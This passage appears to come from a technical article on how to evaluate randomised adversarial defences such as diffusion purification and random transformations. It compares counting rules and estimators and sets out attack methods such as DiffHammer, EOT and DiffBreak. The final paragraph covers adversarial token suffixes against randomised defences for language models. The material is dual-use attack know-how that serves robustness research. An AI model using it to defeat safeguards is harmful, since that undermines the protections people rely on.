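2. Run every candidate through the complete defence many times and keep the one with the highest error rate for each picture.
3. Score the chosen candidate on fresh draws.
4. Report the accuracy together with the number of tries it assumes.

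The evaluator also shouldn't drop a picture after one success, the way a sequential pool does for a deterministic classifier. With fresh draws, the one-try accuracy is again, on average, an upper bound, because the chosen candidate can't be stronger than the strongest permitted one.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a best unbiased estimate of accuracy over $k$ tries exists only with at least $k$ scoring draws per picture, and that the usual estimate from fewer draws tends to overstate robustness. For example, if the defence classifies a picture correctly half the time, the probability that it does so on all of ten tries is 0.1%. An evaluator who extrapolates from one draw will report either 0% or 100%, which averages 50%.

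If $s$ of $n$ draws are correct, the unbiased estimate of the probability that $k$ tries are all correct is $\binom{s}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 18 of 20 draws correct, the estimate for five tries is 55%, whereas raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%.

Croce and Hein handled randomised defences in a similar way when they introduced AutoAttack. For each picture, they took the attack that did better on average over five runs. One defence had 48.81% accuracy under cross-entropy, 49.37% under DLR and 45.56% under the better attack for each picture. They seem to have used the same five runs to choose the attack and to score it, so luck may account for part of the 3.25-point drop from the cross-entropy result.

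### How counting changed the result for random transformations

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied defences that apply random changes, such as blur or added noise, to several copies of a picture and average the resulting class probabilities. They did score on fresh draws: they generated each adversarial example once, ran it through the defence ten times with different random seeds, and reported the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. They described counting any error over several trials as a different threat model, which may be more realistic in some settings and would need a different attack.

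Their AutoAttack results show how much the counting rule matters. The test used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The defence classified 89.04% of unaltered pictures correctly.

| Version of AutoAttack | Any error during the attack counts | Scored on fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with EOT | 77.34% | 85.46% |
| Mode for randomised defences | 83.83% | 88.62% |

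AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences appeared to remove about five points of accuracy, but almost all of that drop disappeared on fresh draws of the defence's randomness. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to AutoAttack stopping at the first error. Against a random defence, the attacker does better to continue until the candidate input is misclassified as often as possible.

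Counting any error gives the lower accuracy, but even the 77.34% was far too high. An attack that Sitawarin and colleagues designed for these defences reduced one-try accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% for the usual EOT attack, which averages the cross-entropy losses. Their attack averaged the logits over the random transformations before computing the margin loss, and it used a search method better suited to noisy gradients. A pool can therefore include lucky errors and still miss nearly all the candidates that reliably fool the defence.

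### One try or ten against diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A classifier labels the cleaned picture. Wang and colleagues tested three versions on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at the 8/255 limit, with ten random purifications of each picture:

| Defence | Unaltered, one try | Unaltered, ten tries | Attacked, one try | Attacked, ten tries |
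|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% | 41.64% | 27.54% |
| LM | 87.77% | 74.61% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

DiffPure makes at least one error on 23% of unaltered pictures when each is submitted ten times. Giving an attacker ten tries instead of one roughly halves the accuracy of DiffPure and LM. The accuracy figures under attack may be somewhat too low, because the algorithm reports the lowest score over all its iterations and uses the same draws to select an iteration and to score it.

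DiffHammer was a stronger attack than PGD with EOT, which left DiffPure with 52.73% accuracy on a single try. EOT averages gradients over random draws, and those gradients can cancel, just as averaged losses can. DiffHammer gives more weight to draws that share a weakness, so the candidate works against a large group of them instead of none.

Whether purification is worth adding can also depend on the number of tries. A network trained with TRADES had 53.1% robust accuracy without purification. With LM purification in front, its robust accuracy was 53.10% for one try and 39.64% for ten under the same attack. The network alone is deterministic, so resending the same picture would not have lowered its accuracy.

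Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in the gradients of earlier attacks, including DiffHammer, and brought robustness under repeated purification below 17.19%. They call it statistically invalid to judge an attack by one purification of the final picture. Their objection holds for repeated tries, because one purification doesn't show whether a picture fails always or only occasionally. It is too strong for average accuracy on one try, which a single purification per picture estimates without bias.

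The number of tries a test should allow depends on the service. Wang and colleagues had a login system in mind, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. Kassis and colleagues note that such a system may block the attacker after about ten attempts, but a spammer can often retry without limit. With unlimited tries, the attacker will eventually succeed with every picture that the defence sometimes gets wrong.

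Kassis and colleagues propose a majority vote over several purified copies. If a candidate fools one copy 20% of the time and all errors go to the same wrong class, it fools a vote of 11 copies only 1.2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds then falls from 89% to 11%. But voting helps strong candidates, since one that fools a single copy 60% of the time fools the vote 75% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that the vote partly protected against standard attacks, but a new attack that changes many neighbouring pixels together defeated it.

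Recent papers still summarise random results differently. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a purification defence, starting with 64 correctly classified pictures. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 iterations and reached a minimum of 21.9%, while an estimate of worst-case robustness gave 14.1%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a new randomised defence using PGD with EOT and five restarts. The defence's accuracy fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, and the paper presents this drop as a sign of informative gradients. But if an error at any step counts as a success for the attack, extra steps would lower accuracy by chance alone. Scoring the final candidates on fresh draws of the defence's randomness would rule that out.

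### Fixing the random draw

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommend removing a defence's randomness where possible. They use "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by resending the same input until it works, which requires seeing only the predicted label. If a defence classifies a picture correctly 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of doing so on all ten of ten tries. If the defender fixes the random seed, the prediction never changes, so that chance stays at 90%.

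A fixed seed protects against an attacker who resends the same input, but it gives a fully informed attacker a fixed target. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) trace how estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in the original evaluation to about 46% in two later ones, and to 16.8% in a test that controlled the randomness. Lucas and colleagues had measured 67% for a version with fixed noise, so their attack was probably too weak to show how much fixing the noise weakens the defence.

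The 16.8% applies to attackers who know the random draw in advance, as with a public seed. Attackers who face fresh, secret draws can't fit the picture to the noise, so the figure is too pessimistic for them. It is still a useful diagnostic. Liu and Wei divide measured robustness into the part that remains when the draw is fixed and the part that exists because randomness makes good attacks harder to find. A better attack may reduce the second part. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the draw as a routine check, since an attack that fails even then is probably faulty.

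Even when counted correctly, the pooled number can overstate robustness if the attacks search poorly. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, several randomised defences still showed over 60% robustness against an attack that adds 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to a prompt, though their true robustness in that setting was probably low. The paper therefore recommends reporting a certified lower bound on robustness beside the attack result for such defences.
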